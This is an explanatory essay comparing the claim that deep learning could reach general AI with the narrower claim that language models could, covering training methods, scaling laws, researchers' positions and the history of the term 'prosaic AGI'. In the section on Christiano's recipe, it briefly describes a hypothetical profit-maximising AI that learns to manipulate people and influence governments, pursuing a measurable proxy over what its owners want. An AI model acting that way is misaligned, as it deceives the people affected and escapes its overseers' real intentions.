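# Deep Learning or Language Models: Two Claims About Which Existing Methods Could Reach General AI

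## Neural networks, gradient training and language models

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) commonly means an AI system that does most cognitive work at or above human level, though companies and forecasters draw the line in different places. Nearly every system that people now discuss as a step towards AGI, from chatbots to self-driving cars, uses deep learning, which means training many-layered neural networks by gradient descent. Language models, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, are one of several products of deep learning. Researchers disagree about how much of this approach would have to change to reach AGI. Their arguments are easier to follow if the reader knows which parts are common to all deep learning and which are specific to language models.

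### A network, a loss and one training step

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns input numbers, such as the brightness of pixels or codes for words, into output numbers. It does this through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters, adds up the results, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, such as replacing any negative value with zero. Without this last step, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer can. Engineers choose how the layers are arranged, which is called the network's architecture, and training sets the weights.

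Training uses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. Gradient descent reduces the loss by adjusting the network's weights. Consider a network with one weight, w, that multiplies its input x to give the output w × x. A training example pairs the input 2 with the correct output 10, and w starts at 3, so the network outputs 6. If the loss is the squared error, it is (6 − 10)² = 16. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as w changes, here 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16. It is negative, so increasing w slightly would reduce the loss. Gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from w. With a learning rate of 0.05, the new weight is 3 − 0.05 × (−16) = 3.8. The network now outputs 7.6, and the loss is 5.76. A second step takes w to 4.28 and the loss to about 2.07, and further steps bring w closer to 5, where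 the loss is zero.

A large network has billions of weights, and the backpropagation algorithm computes the gradient for all of them in one backward pass through the layers. Training then adjusts every weight slightly and repeats the process with the next batch of examples, often millions of times. The procedure doesn't depend on what the numbers represent, so the same method trains systems that have little else in common.

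| System | Data | Typical architecture | What lowers the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Photographs with labels | Convolutional network or transformer | A higher probability on the right label |
| Game player | Games the program plays against itself | Convolutional network joined to a search over moves | Better predictions of the winner and of the moves the search prefers |
| Video predictor | Footage, sometimes with a record of actions | Transformer over patches of the image | Better predictions of hidden or later footage |
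| Language model | Text and computer code | Transformer | A higher probability on the token that really comes next |

The game player in the table is an example of reinforcement learning, in which the network's own behaviour produces the training data. The network acts and receives a score, and gradient steps make the actions that led to good scores more probable. AlphaZero, a 2017 DeepMind program, learned chess this way without studying human games and beat the specialised chess engine Stockfish. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the news site Transformer, groups AlphaZero with other deep learning systems that are not language models. The network that steers Waymo's driverless cars has driven more than 200 million miles on roads and billions more in simulation, but it cannot write text. Google's Genie 3 turns a text prompt into an explorable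 video scene. Meta's V-JEPA 2 predicts an abstract representation of missing footage rather than its pixels.

### How developers make a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Its loss on each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. If the text continues with "Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.25, the loss is about 1.39; at a probability of 0.5 it would be about 0.69. Humans don't have to label the text, because the correct answer for each prediction is the next token.

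The usual architecture is the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Earlier language networks were mostly recurrent. They processed one position at a time and carried a running summary forward, so they could not process the thousandth word until they had processed the 999 before it. The transformer replaces the running summary with an operation called attention. For each position, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the position's query with the keys of the positions available to it, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values. In "Anna put the kettle on and waited for it to boil", the position of "it" might put most of its weight on "kettle". In a language model, each position can use only itself and earlier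 positions, so a passage of a thousand tokens gives about a thousand predictions to learn from, and the hardware can compute them all at once. This parallelism made it practical to train on very large bodies of text.

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage. The weights start at random values, and gradient descent adjusts them to predict text gathered from web pages, books and code. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual quantity in the trillions of tokens; SmolLM3, a small open model, used 11.2 trillion. Developers often start with general web text and shift towards mathematics and code later in the run. The result is a base model, which continues any text plausibly. By learning to predict text on this scale, the weights come to encode a good deal of grammar, many facts and patterns of reasoning. But a base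 model given a question may well continue with more questions, as a web page might.

Tuning on human feedback deals with that problem. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-step version carried out at OpenAI with 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked alternative answers from the model, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. People preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Tuning had changed how the smaller model used its knowledge, without giving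 it more knowledge than the larger one.

A reward model is only a learned estimate of human preferences. For tasks where a program can check the answer directly, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) bases the reward on that check instead. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name and a simple rule that gives a fixed reward if the checker finds the answer correct and zero otherwise, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The method suits mathematics problems with known solutions and code that must pass a set of tests.

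In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek-AI applied the method directly to a base model, without giving it human-written reasoning to imitate. The model produced 16 answers to each question. The training algorithm subtracted the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divided the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25, so each right answer gets a score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Gradient steps then make the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the correctness reward, so the method needs a base model that already succeeds sometimes. Over the run, accuracy on the problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6%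 to 77.9%. The answers also grew much longer, as the model began writing out checks and second attempts that no one had shown it in this training.

*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, describes effort shifting from pretraining to the later stages as fresh training text runs short. But according to Transformer, most of a language model's knowledge still comes from pretraining. The term "language model" normally refers to the network after all of these stages, and many current models take in images as well as text.

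### What stays fixed, and what the scaffold adds

When training ends, the developer freezes the weights. Each later use of the model computes an answer from a prompt without changing the network. A chatbot seems to remember the start of a conversation only because the software resends the whole conversation with every new message. The text that the model can take in at once is its context window, which has to hold everything specific to the task, including the instructions, the documents and the results so far. A model can pick up a new notation from a few examples in the window and use it correctly, but it loses the notation in the next conversation unless someone supplies the examples again. Windows have grown a great deal but are still finite, and in a standard transformer the amount of computation rises with the square of the text's length.

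Ordinary software around the model makes up for part of this. Van Duijn and colleagues call it a harness; another common name is scaffold. A scaffold builds the prompt, calls the model and reads the output. If the output contains a request to run code or search the web, the scaffold does so, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, repeating this until the task is finished. It can also save notes to a file and put them back in the context days later. In one early design, Tree of Thoughts, the scaffold searched through possible lines of reasoning. To make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13, for example, it prompted the model for possible next steps, then prompted it again to rate them. The scaffold itself kept the list of partial solutions and returned to an earlier step when a line of reasoning failed. The model's weights stayed the same throughout. A language model in such a loop is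 an agent. It can work for hours on a piece of software, and some of what it achieves is due to the loop.

### What the scaling law predicts

Much of the confidence in larger language models rests on a regularity in pretraining. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and found that a short formula described their final loss:

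L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. The constants A, B, a and b come from fitting the curve to the results. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues later found in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Using data recovered from a published chart, they estimated E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658.

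With those numbers, the formula can compare two models trained with the same computing budget. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 1.817 + 0.050 + 0.132, or about 2.00. Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla had only 70 billion weights but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. That gives 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.97, so the smaller model should perform better. It did, scoring more than seven percentage points higher on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. By the same formula, halving the size term takes about seven times as many weights.

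The formula fits well but not exactly. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) notes that it assumes model size and data do not interact in their effect on the loss, and *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that more flexible curves match the Chinchilla runs better. Small experiments can also miss the pattern entirely. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues saw no scaling law when they tried 4 combinations of training settings at each model size, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one.

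More important for any forecast of AGI, the equation predicts loss, which is averaged over every token in the text, so an ability can appear while the loss hardly changes. If the answers to long multiplications made up one token in a million, a model could go from hopeless to perfect at them with a negligible change in loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them. On the rest, performance jumped suddenly, fluctuated, stayed flat or even got worse as the loss fell. Loss is still informative, because models trained on the same data to the same loss tend to have much the same abilities. But someone usually has to train a model to that loss to find out what those abilities are, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes predicting them as an unsolved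 problem. The formula also has no term for RLVR or for a scaffold, and DeepSeek's gain in mathematics came with N unchanged and no further pretraining.

The broad claim is that deep learning will reach AGI with no replacement of its basic method. The narrow claim is that language models will reach it through scaling and further training by the methods now in use.

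## The two claims stated exactly

The broad claim fixes only the basic method, gradient descent on a many-layered network, and allows new data, losses and architectures. It is true if someone reaches AGI with an architecture as different from the transformer as the transformer was from recurrent networks. It is false if AGI needs a learning rule that replaces gradient descent, or a design that relies on explicit symbols and programs for an essential part of its reasoning.

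The narrow claim also requires the network to start with pretraining on text, and it limits later training to the kinds developers were using at the end of 2026, such as human feedback and RLVR. Without a fixed date, "methods now in use" would expand every year to include the latest inventions, so people could call almost any successful system a language model and nothing would count against the claim. Both claims also assume amounts of data and computation that people could really supply. Without that limit, neither claim would mean much, because a large enough network can in principle fit any set of examples.

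### One claim inside the other

A language model is a neural network trained by gradient descent. If a language model reaches AGI, deep learning has reached AGI, so the narrow claim entails the broad one. The broad claim could be true even if the narrow one is false, because AGI might come from a network that learned mainly from video, from simulated worlds or from a robot's own actions.

A sound argument that gradient-trained networks can't apply what they know to unfamiliar situations would therefore refute both claims, while a sound argument that text contains too little information about the physical world would refute only the narrow one. Similarly, a language model that masters a new kind of cognitive work supports both claims, but AlphaZero's skill at chess supports the broad claim and has little bearing on the narrow one.

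The nesting also limits the probabilities that anyone can consistently hold:

P(broad) = P(narrow) + P(broad but not narrow)

Nobody can consistently give the narrow claim a higher probability than the broad one. Suppose someone gives the narrow claim 40% and the broad claim 85%. That leaves 45% for deep learning reaching AGI by a route other than language models, and 15% for deep learning not reaching it at all. If this person then becomes convinced that text prediction can't produce long-range planning, and cuts the narrow claim to 10%, the broad claim can stay at 85%, with the probability of another deep learning route rising from 45% to 75%. The broad claim should fall only if the reason for doubting language models is also a reason for doubting other neural networks.

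So the two claims are compatible. The narrow claim conflicts with the view that the broad claim is true and the narrow one false. The narrow claim entails the broad one, provided the same rule for scaffolds applies to both. If a language model may use a scaffold and still count as having reached AGI, then so may any other network.

### Who holds which position

The plainest statements of the narrow claim come from people who reject it. According to *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026), the prevailing belief in the AI industry is that training ever-larger models on internet-scale data will eventually produce models that reason at or above human level in every domain. *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (Chang, 2026) describes two groups. People with the "scaling view" think current architectures may need only more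 computation, more data and better training. Those with the "reasoning-model view" keep the same network and add longer chains of reasoning, improved by reinforcement learning. Both groups hold the narrow claim as defined here.

Such attributions need some care. Chang cites Hoffmann and colleagues for the scaling view, but their formula predicts only loss. A company that spends heavily on larger language models may expect them only to be useful.

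Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, is the best-known person to accept the broad claim and reject the narrow one. According to Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), LeCun thinks the first AGIs may come from deep learning but not from language models. LeCun has also called the symbolic alternative "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn, according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told the same article's reporter that adding hand-crafted symbols is probably a mistake, but this leaves open whether he thinks today's gradient descent is enough.

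Others reject both claims. Sublime (2025) argues in *The AI Race* that deep neural networks have too many limitations to be good candidates for any AGI. *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, an essay in Noema, also rejects both. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects AGI to combine insights from deep learning with something else, and campaigns for systems that join neural networks to symbols. "Neither" therefore includes people who would keep neural networks as one part of an AGI.

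Some critics of language models are also critics of deep learning, such as the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes (2023) thinks language models are unlikely to become "transformative AI", his term for AI that would radically change the world. He also thinks the most likely route to it lies outside deep learning, and points out that the brain's neural networks are not "deep" and differ from artificial ones in other ways. By the definitions used here, he leans towards "neither". He says the distinction matters little for his own safety research, because either route could produce the kind of system he studies.

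### Versions of the narrow claim

People who say that language models will never reach AGI can mean several things. A comment beneath Byrnes's post on the forum LessWrong separates three of them:

- The exact present setup will never reach AGI, however large it becomes.
- A transformer trained on the language objective never will, though a transformer trained on other kinds of data or another objective would.
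- A language model with the transformer architecture never will, though one with another architecture or training process would.

The last two look almost identical, since a transformer trained on the language objective is a language model with the transformer architecture. But a sceptic who blames the objective would keep the transformer and train it on something else, while one who blames the transformer might keep predicting text with a different network.

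Negating each denial gives a version of the narrow claim. "The present setup but bigger" is the easiest version to refute, because it is false if even one change of design is necessary. A need to change the data mixture or the later training wouldn't refute the versions that specify a transformer, but a proof that attention can't support some necessary ability would. That proof still wouldn't refute the narrow claim as defined above, which requires a network pretrained on text but not a transformer.

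The choice of version has practical consequences. In 2023 campaigners called for a pause in training the largest models. Byrnes thought a pause was probably good if transformative AI would resemble existing language models, and probably counterproductive if it would be very different. In the second case, transformative AI would need a better algorithm, and he expected limits on scaling to lead more researchers to look for one.

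#### Scaling alone, or scaling with improvements

Nobody has tested scaling alone for long, because developers keep changing their training methods, for example by adding reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). DeepSeek's gains from RLVR lay outside the scaling law, so they can't refute a 2022 prediction that scaling alone would fall short. But they do count in favour of a prediction that language models would keep improving through scaling together with the usual flow of inventions.

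Alexander suggests judging how large an invention counts as usual by thinking of AI methods as a family tree and asking which ancestor AGI will share with today's chatbots. In his list, modern deep learning dates from 2010, the transformer and the language model from 2017, chatbots tuned on human feedback from 2022, and long chains of thought from 2024. An AGI that branched off after 2017 would be a descendant of language models. One that branched off between 2010 and 2017 would fit "broad but not narrow", and an earlier branch would fit neither claim.

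The tree gives only a rough rule, since engineers can also combine branches, but it does help separate a strict form of the narrow claim from a loose one. The strict form, used here, allows refinements of existing methods, such as cleaner data or better automatic checkers for RLVR. The loose form also allows new training stages on the scale of those added in 2022 and 2024. Many people who expect language models to reach AGI probably have the loose form in mind. It is easier to defend, but each new stage it allows brings it closer to the broad claim.

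#### Able to reach AGI, or first to reach it

Suppose language models would reach AGI in 2040, but a system trained mainly on video gets there in 2035. In that case, language models can reach AGI but are not first. In a footnote, Byrnes accepts that more than one path may be viable and offers a weaker wording of his view, that language models will stall, or slow down so much that another path gets there instead.

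The narrow claim here is about ability, meaning whether language models would reach AGI if developers kept scaling and training them. Which method gets there first also depends on how much money and talent each one attracts. The narrow claim implies the broad one when both are about ability, or when both are about which method comes first. But "language models can reach AGI" doesn't imply "deep learning will get there first", because a method outside deep learning might be quicker. And if a language model invents a different kind of system that reaches AGI, that alone doesn't make the narrow claim true.

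Language models could also keep improving and still fall short of general AI. In a note added to his post in June 2026, Byrnes said he regretted the word "plateau". He pointed out that chess engines still get better with every version, and nobody expects them to take over the world. On a test of half chess puzzles and half sports trivia, an engine would level off at 50% while its chess kept improving. He thinks language models may be similar, getting better at some things while always remaining bad at others that matter a great deal. Rising scores can't show whether this is true unless the tests cover those other things.

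### Hard cases

Future systems may not resemble a present chatbot, and the definitions have to sort them too.

A language model trained mostly by RLVR, for example one that uses 5% of its training computation for pretraining and 95% for RLVR, still falls under the narrow claim, because that claim covers later reinforcement learning and sets no limit on its share. It also belongs there because pretraining on text supplies the early successes that RLVR builds on. If developers could skip the text stage and reach AGI from random weights, as AlphaZero reached strong chess, only the broad claim would apply.

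**A multimodal model.** A model that takes in images can still be a language model, but it is harder to classify when text is only one of many kinds of training data. *Position* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) quotes a 2022 paper by Reed and colleagues, which held that scaling data, computation and model size while "continually broadening the training distribution" could produce a generally capable agent. A single transformer trained that way on text, video and motor commands might use the same architecture and much the same loss as a language model. It belongs under the narrow claim if most of its general ability comes from text, and under "broad but not narrow" if it needs the other data to reach AGI. Researchers could test this by training a second model without the video and motor commands and comparing the two.

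**A robot policy built on a language model.** A robot's policy is the network that turns sensor data into actions. Engineers can train a language model further on recordings of robots at work, or they can use it to write plans and have a separate controller handle the movements. Either robot counts as deep learning if its controller is also a gradient-trained network. AGI here means doing most cognitive work, so a robot's physical skill is only weak evidence for the narrow claim, and clumsiness is no evidence against it.

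The case matters more if physical experience is necessary for thinking well. A chapter in the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025) argues that it is. According to the chapter, an agent that only observes text or video can't learn to act for itself, and agents get the common sense they need only through interaction. If that is right, and the language model became generally intelligent only after practice in a body, then language training was a useful start and the narrow claim is false. Byrnes shares the chapter's doubts about language models but finds it very hard to imagine that a literal robot body will be necessary.

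**A language model whose weights update daily.** A developer could run a few more gradient steps every night on the day's conversations and results, instead of freezing the model's weights between releases. If the usual losses and reinforcement learning were enough, the system would fit the narrow claim, because it would only be getting more of the same training. The narrow claim would fail if the model forgot old skills as it learned new ones and the fix was a new kind of memory or learning procedure. The broad claim would still hold as long as the new procedure relied on gradient descent.

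**A language model inside elaborate software.** Chang calls language models "necessary but insufficient". He wants a layer above them that selects the relevant patterns, checks whether a line of reasoning supports its conclusion, keeps a record of commitments and decides when to answer or refuse. In one demonstration, he gives models two examples in which a minus sign means addition, such as 7 − 4 = 11. Every leading model he tested then answered 11 to "8 − 3". Chang infers that the models already contain the patterns they need but lack control over which ones apply. The demonstration shows that a short prompt can redirect a model, but it gives less support to the claim that control is the main thing missing.

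Much of Chang's layer is a scaffold. He says that language models alone are insufficient, but his proposal is still a version of the narrow claim if existing models can do the checking and deciding when the layer prompts them to. The proposal falls outside the narrow claim if the layer has to contain reasoning that no language model can supply.

Liao and colleagues prefer a system of many specialised agents to a single large model. They argue that a network that minimises its average loss over very different tasks has to compromise between them, whereas a router can send each task to a specialist. Their mathematics assumes a single network that makes no use of the structure in its data, which poorly describes a trained language model. In any case, the narrow claim doesn't depend on the number of models, so it also covers a team of language models joined by ordinary software.

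Belova and colleagues also want specialists, namely small language models trained using knowledge graphs and formal logic. The result is still an ordinary language model if the graphs and logic only help to write the training text, but it is a hybrid if the finished system needs them to reason.

### What the AAAI survey asked

One survey question on AGI left all this open. For its 2025 report, AAAI surveyed 475 people, of whom 67% were mainly in academia, 19% were in corporate research and about 20% were students. The most widely quoted result was that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The 76% is probably not a share of all 475, because respondents chose which themes to answer. Slightly over 55% of respondents answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI.

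"Current AI approaches" could mean language models or all of deep learning, and "scaling up" could exclude new training methods or assume them. People from all three camps could therefore answer "unlikely". LeCun could give that answer because he rejects language models, and Marcus because he thinks neural networks need symbols. Even someone who accepts the loose form of the narrow claim could give it, because they think language models will need a few more inventions of the usual size.

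The report interpreted the result as doubt about whether current machine learning paradigms are sufficient, which is close to doubt about the broad claim. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* narrowed it to doubt about an approach that relies on predicting the next word, and The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* to doubt about language models. Ticong (2025) broadened it in the headline of *Billions of Dollars Down the Drain?*, where 76% of researchers consider AGI itself an "unrealistic goal", but the article limits their doubt to current approaches.

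A different question in the survey comes closer to testing the broad claim. AAAI asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques human-level reasoning would require, and 61.8% of those who answered put it at 50% or more. Scientific American reported that the vast majority of members did not think neural networks alone would be enough. But there is no agreed way to measure a percentage of symbolic techniques, so two respondents could picture the same machine and give very different answers. The Scientific American article, for example, treats AlphaGo, in which a neural network guides a search through possible moves, as a mixture of neural and symbolic AI, while many researchers would call its close relative AlphaZero a triumph of deep learning.

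The answers also date from early 2025 at the latest, before most of the progress from RLVR. A new survey could include separate questions about language models and deep learning as a whole, to show how many of the sceptics agree with LeCun and how many with Marcus.

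## How "prosaic AGI" came to mean language models

The phrase "prosaic AGI" comes from a blog post that Paul Christiano published in November 2016 for researchers in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. Christiano argued that AGI might come from the kinds of methods that existed in 2016, so researchers might already know what powerful AI would look like. He was responding to a common view that useful alignment work had to wait until they knew more about this.

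By his definition, prosaic AGI can replicate human behaviour but involves no "qualitatively new ideas" about how intelligence works. Ten years later, many people use the phrase for large language models, which play no special part in the original post. The meaning changed with little argument as the most impressive systems changed.

### Christiano's recipe

Christiano thought a large neural network could plausibly replicate "fast" human cognition, the kind of thinking people do in a moment. Engineers would connect the network to simple mechanisms such as short- and long-term memory and attention, and train the combined system with some variant of reinforcement learning.

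He expected reinforcement learning to matter most beyond the human level, because he thought other frameworks would need new ideas to exceed that level. A network that learns by imitation can only copy human performance, but one trained on reward can keep improving after it surpasses humans. His example was a company run by software that learns to maximise profit. It might beat human firms at making cheap goods, and also at manipulating people and influencing governments. Its shareholders could measure and reward profit, but they would have no ready way to reward what they really wanted.

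He deliberately left many details open, including the architecture, the optimisation strategy and any auxiliary training objectives. Researchers would learn these by building the system, but he argued that not knowing them was no reason to wait. Even if the right approach to alignment depended entirely on one unknown detail, knowing it in advance would speed up the work by a factor of at most 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely possibility. If four architectures were equally likely, for example, p would be 1/4, and knowing the right one in advance would make the work at most four times faster.

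Christiano's condition is close to the broad claim about deep learning, but a little stricter. A system with a new architecture based on a deep discovery about intelligence could still learn by gradient descent, so it would satisfy the broad claim without being prosaic.

He put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10%. He saw no convincing argument against it. Over the previous 30 years, learning algorithms with plenty of computation and data had done surprisingly well compared with methods that required an understanding of how to think. A 10% chance is enough to justify preparing, but it is far from a prediction that existing methods will succeed.

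### From game players to GPT-3

In the 2010s, most people interested in AGI looked to reinforcement learning, according to *Simulators* (2022), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture. Google Brain's *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, published in 2016, the same year as Christiano's post, by contrast said better language models were valuable because they often improved speech recognition and translation.

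Results over the next few years fitted Christiano's recipe well. AlphaZero mastered Go and chess, and its successor MuZero learned to predict rewards and plan with those predictions. AlphaStar reached human level at the video game StarCraft II by training against hundreds of rival versions of itself. OpenAI's Dactyl learned to control a robot hand by training in millions of varied simulations. But each system did one kind of task, and engineers had to supply a suitable game or simulator.

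Variety in the training data turned out to be important. Gwern's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes agents trained on levels of simple video games. Agents trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels individually and got worse at others, but agents trained on thousands began to succeed on levels they had never seen. Text from the internet offered much more variety than any set of games, and nobody had to program it.

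OpenAI's GPT-3, released in May 2020, showed how much a network could learn from that text. It had 175 billion weights, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and could attempt translation, arithmetic or anagrams after a few examples in its prompt. Its training took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day. That was only about twice the estimate for AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program that played Go.

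GPT-3 also came with a curve to extrapolate. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had published scaling laws for language models earlier that year, and GPT-3 continued the trend. In the version that Gwern uses, the loss is

L = 2.57 × C^−0.048

where C is the training computation in petaflop/s-days. With C at 3,640, the formula gives 1.73, and a thousand times as much computation gives 1.24. When Gwern asked what new abilities would come with the lower loss, the answer was that nobody seemed to know. Still, companies now had a simple plan for improving language models and some evidence that the plan worked.

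Gwern's own hypothesis covered much more than language, and both its strong and weak versions belong to the broad claim. Gwern proposed that intelligence comes from "simple neural units & learning algorithms applied to diverse experiences" at a very large scale. In the strong version, researchers need one scalable architecture, such as attention or convolutions, and more sophisticated behaviour emerges as they train bigger networks on more tasks. Gwern attributed the weaker version to DeepMind, where researchers expected to invent the parts of a brain-like system one by one and then scale each part.

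Gwern thought GPT was "not the whole picture, but a big part" of AGI, and the essay explained why with an analogy from Yann LeCun. LeCun compared intelligence to a cake, in which learning from unlabelled data is the cake itself, supervised learning is the icing, and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top. GPT-3 suggested that learning from unlabelled data was finally starting to work. Gwern imagined a future agent built around a transformer trained on video, text, photographs and robot data. The agent would learn and plan like MuZero on thousands of tasks, including coding. In October 2025 Gwern marked the passage "Roughly, yes". The forecast was right about reinforcement learning on many coding tasks, but less accurate about MuZero. DeepSeek's training method, for instance, has nothing like MuZero's search over possible moves.

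### Cotra's forecast left the data open

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, was less committed to language. As Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, explains, her method uses the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI". The term means AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution, so it describes effects on the world and is not quite the same as AGI. Her main hypotheses scale up the neural networks of the time until they do roughly as much computation as a brain, and then estimate the cost of training them:

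training computation = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model does per second of its own experience. H is the horizon length, roughly how much experience it takes to judge whether the model is doing well. The rest of the formula gives the number of stretches of that length the model needs, which grows with its parameter count, P. K and α come from evidence about how other networks learn.

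The formula does not require a model that works with text. Cotra estimated how often the network would have to run by considering one model that produces a token at a time and another that chooses an action at a time. The first would need a few runs per second to keep up with human speech, and the second would need 4 to 10 per second to match human reaction times. Both rates fell within the range she used.

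The horizon made a much bigger difference. It might be as short as one token for producing passable English, but it could be years for a skill whose results take years to show. Depending on the horizon, her median estimate for the total ranged from about 10^31 to about 10^38 operations, a factor of ten million.

Cotra expected language models with short horizons to be useful. In 2020 she proposed building a customer service model by training it on internet text, tuning it on call transcripts, and then using reinforcement learning to improve its answers according to human ratings. Two years later, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described much the same sequence. Cotra also suggested rewarding a coding model when its programs passed unit tests, an early description of what people now call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). She presented both methods as ways to automate parts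 of the economy, but thought a transformative model might need much longer horizons.

Cold Takes' *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"* defines deep learning just as broadly, without tying it to any kind of data. Under such a definition, GPT-3 was one example among many, but it was the one that more and more alignment researchers had in mind.

### "GPT-N" becomes the usual example

Soon after GPT-3, some writers began to ask whether language models in particular could lead to AGI. In *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, Steven Byrnes argued with very low confidence that even a much larger GPT might lack some of the calculations that general intelligence needs. In 2023 he added a warning that readers shouldn't assume he still agreed with it.

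*How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, a sceptical post on LessWrong, collects similar remarks from 2020 and 2021. The AI researcher Connor Leahy suggested that a large enough transformer could serve as a world model for an otherwise simple reinforcement learning agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the alignment field, thought GPT-N plus "a few other things" could be dangerous. In July 2021 Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who later joined Anthropic, wrote that "prosaic alignment might be the only kind we get". The post described the idea of scaled transformers plus simple additions as "in the water" among safety researchers, but reported no detailed defence of it. It predicted that a completely different architecture would soon overtake the transformer, but transformers are still the usual choice for language models.

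GPT-3 had a large network and attention, but it lacked the other half of what Christiano described, which was reinforcement learning and memory beyond the context window. The additions mattered because people who spoke of "GPT-N plus a few other things" were adding these missing parts. But they named only the language model, so it was easy to treat everything else as a detail.

Christiano's work also shifted toward language models. Filan (2021), who interviewed him for a podcast, says that Christiano joined OpenAI after his doctorate and eventually ran its language model alignment team. This doesn't show that he had adopted the narrow claim, since he had argued in 2016 for working with whatever concrete models were available.

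*Simulators*, from September 2022, is an example of a broad idea taking a narrow name. It considers what would happen if networks trained purely by prediction kept improving, and its definition covers text, computer code, images and game states. Yet it uses "GPT" as a general term for transformers that predict the next token, and nearly all its discussion is about language. Conjecture argued that older alignment theory fitted these models badly because it described an agent with its own goal. A language model can write a villain's part in one passage and his opponent's in the next. Other alignment writers in 2022 still treated an agent trained by reinforcement learning as the standard case.

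ChatGPT arrived two months later. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander described it as GPT playing a helpful assistant, a character it had learned to maintain through reinforcement learning from human ratings. The public now had a product to associate with "AI". Language models also became a main subject of study for alignment researchers, partly because they were the most general systems available to test. So "prosaic AGI", a phrase about current methods, came to refer to language models.

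### Reinforcement learning returns

The human feedback used to train ChatGPT shaped how it responded to users more than it taught new skills. From 2024, developers also used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to teach models reasoning, and ran the models inside scaffolds, software that lets them use tools and work in steps.

A language model agent of 2026 therefore resembles Christiano's recipe more closely than GPT-3 did. It has a large network for fast judgements and simple software for memory, and reinforcement learning makes up a growing part of its training. But its ability comes mainly from pretraining on text, which the recipe didn't single out.

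How much the reinforcement learning contributes is disputed. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes attributes most of the competence of today's language models to imitation and expects future AI to depend on reinforcement learning instead. If he is right, reinforcement learning has so far made less of a comeback than the new training methods suggest.

### "Existing methods" means something new each year

Christiano's 2016 definition was about ideas, but later ones are about resemblance or scale. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, "prosaic AI" is AI that looks like current systems. A reference site on AI safety describes prosaic alignment as assuming that techniques already in use would produce AGI if developers scaled them far enough. Both sound like paraphrases of the 2016 definition, but the meaning of "current" and "already", like that of "today", depends on when someone reads them,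 so a phrase that might have referred to a Go player in 2017 referred to a chatbot by 2023.

Suppose someone said in 2020 that existing methods would reach AGI. Developers then added tuning on human feedback in 2022 and RLVR in 2024. That person can repeat the claim in 2026 without admitting any error, because "existing methods" now includes both. A sceptic who said in 2020 that AGI would need a new idea can also avoid admitting error by calling each addition the new idea, so the two could disagree for decades without either conceding anything.

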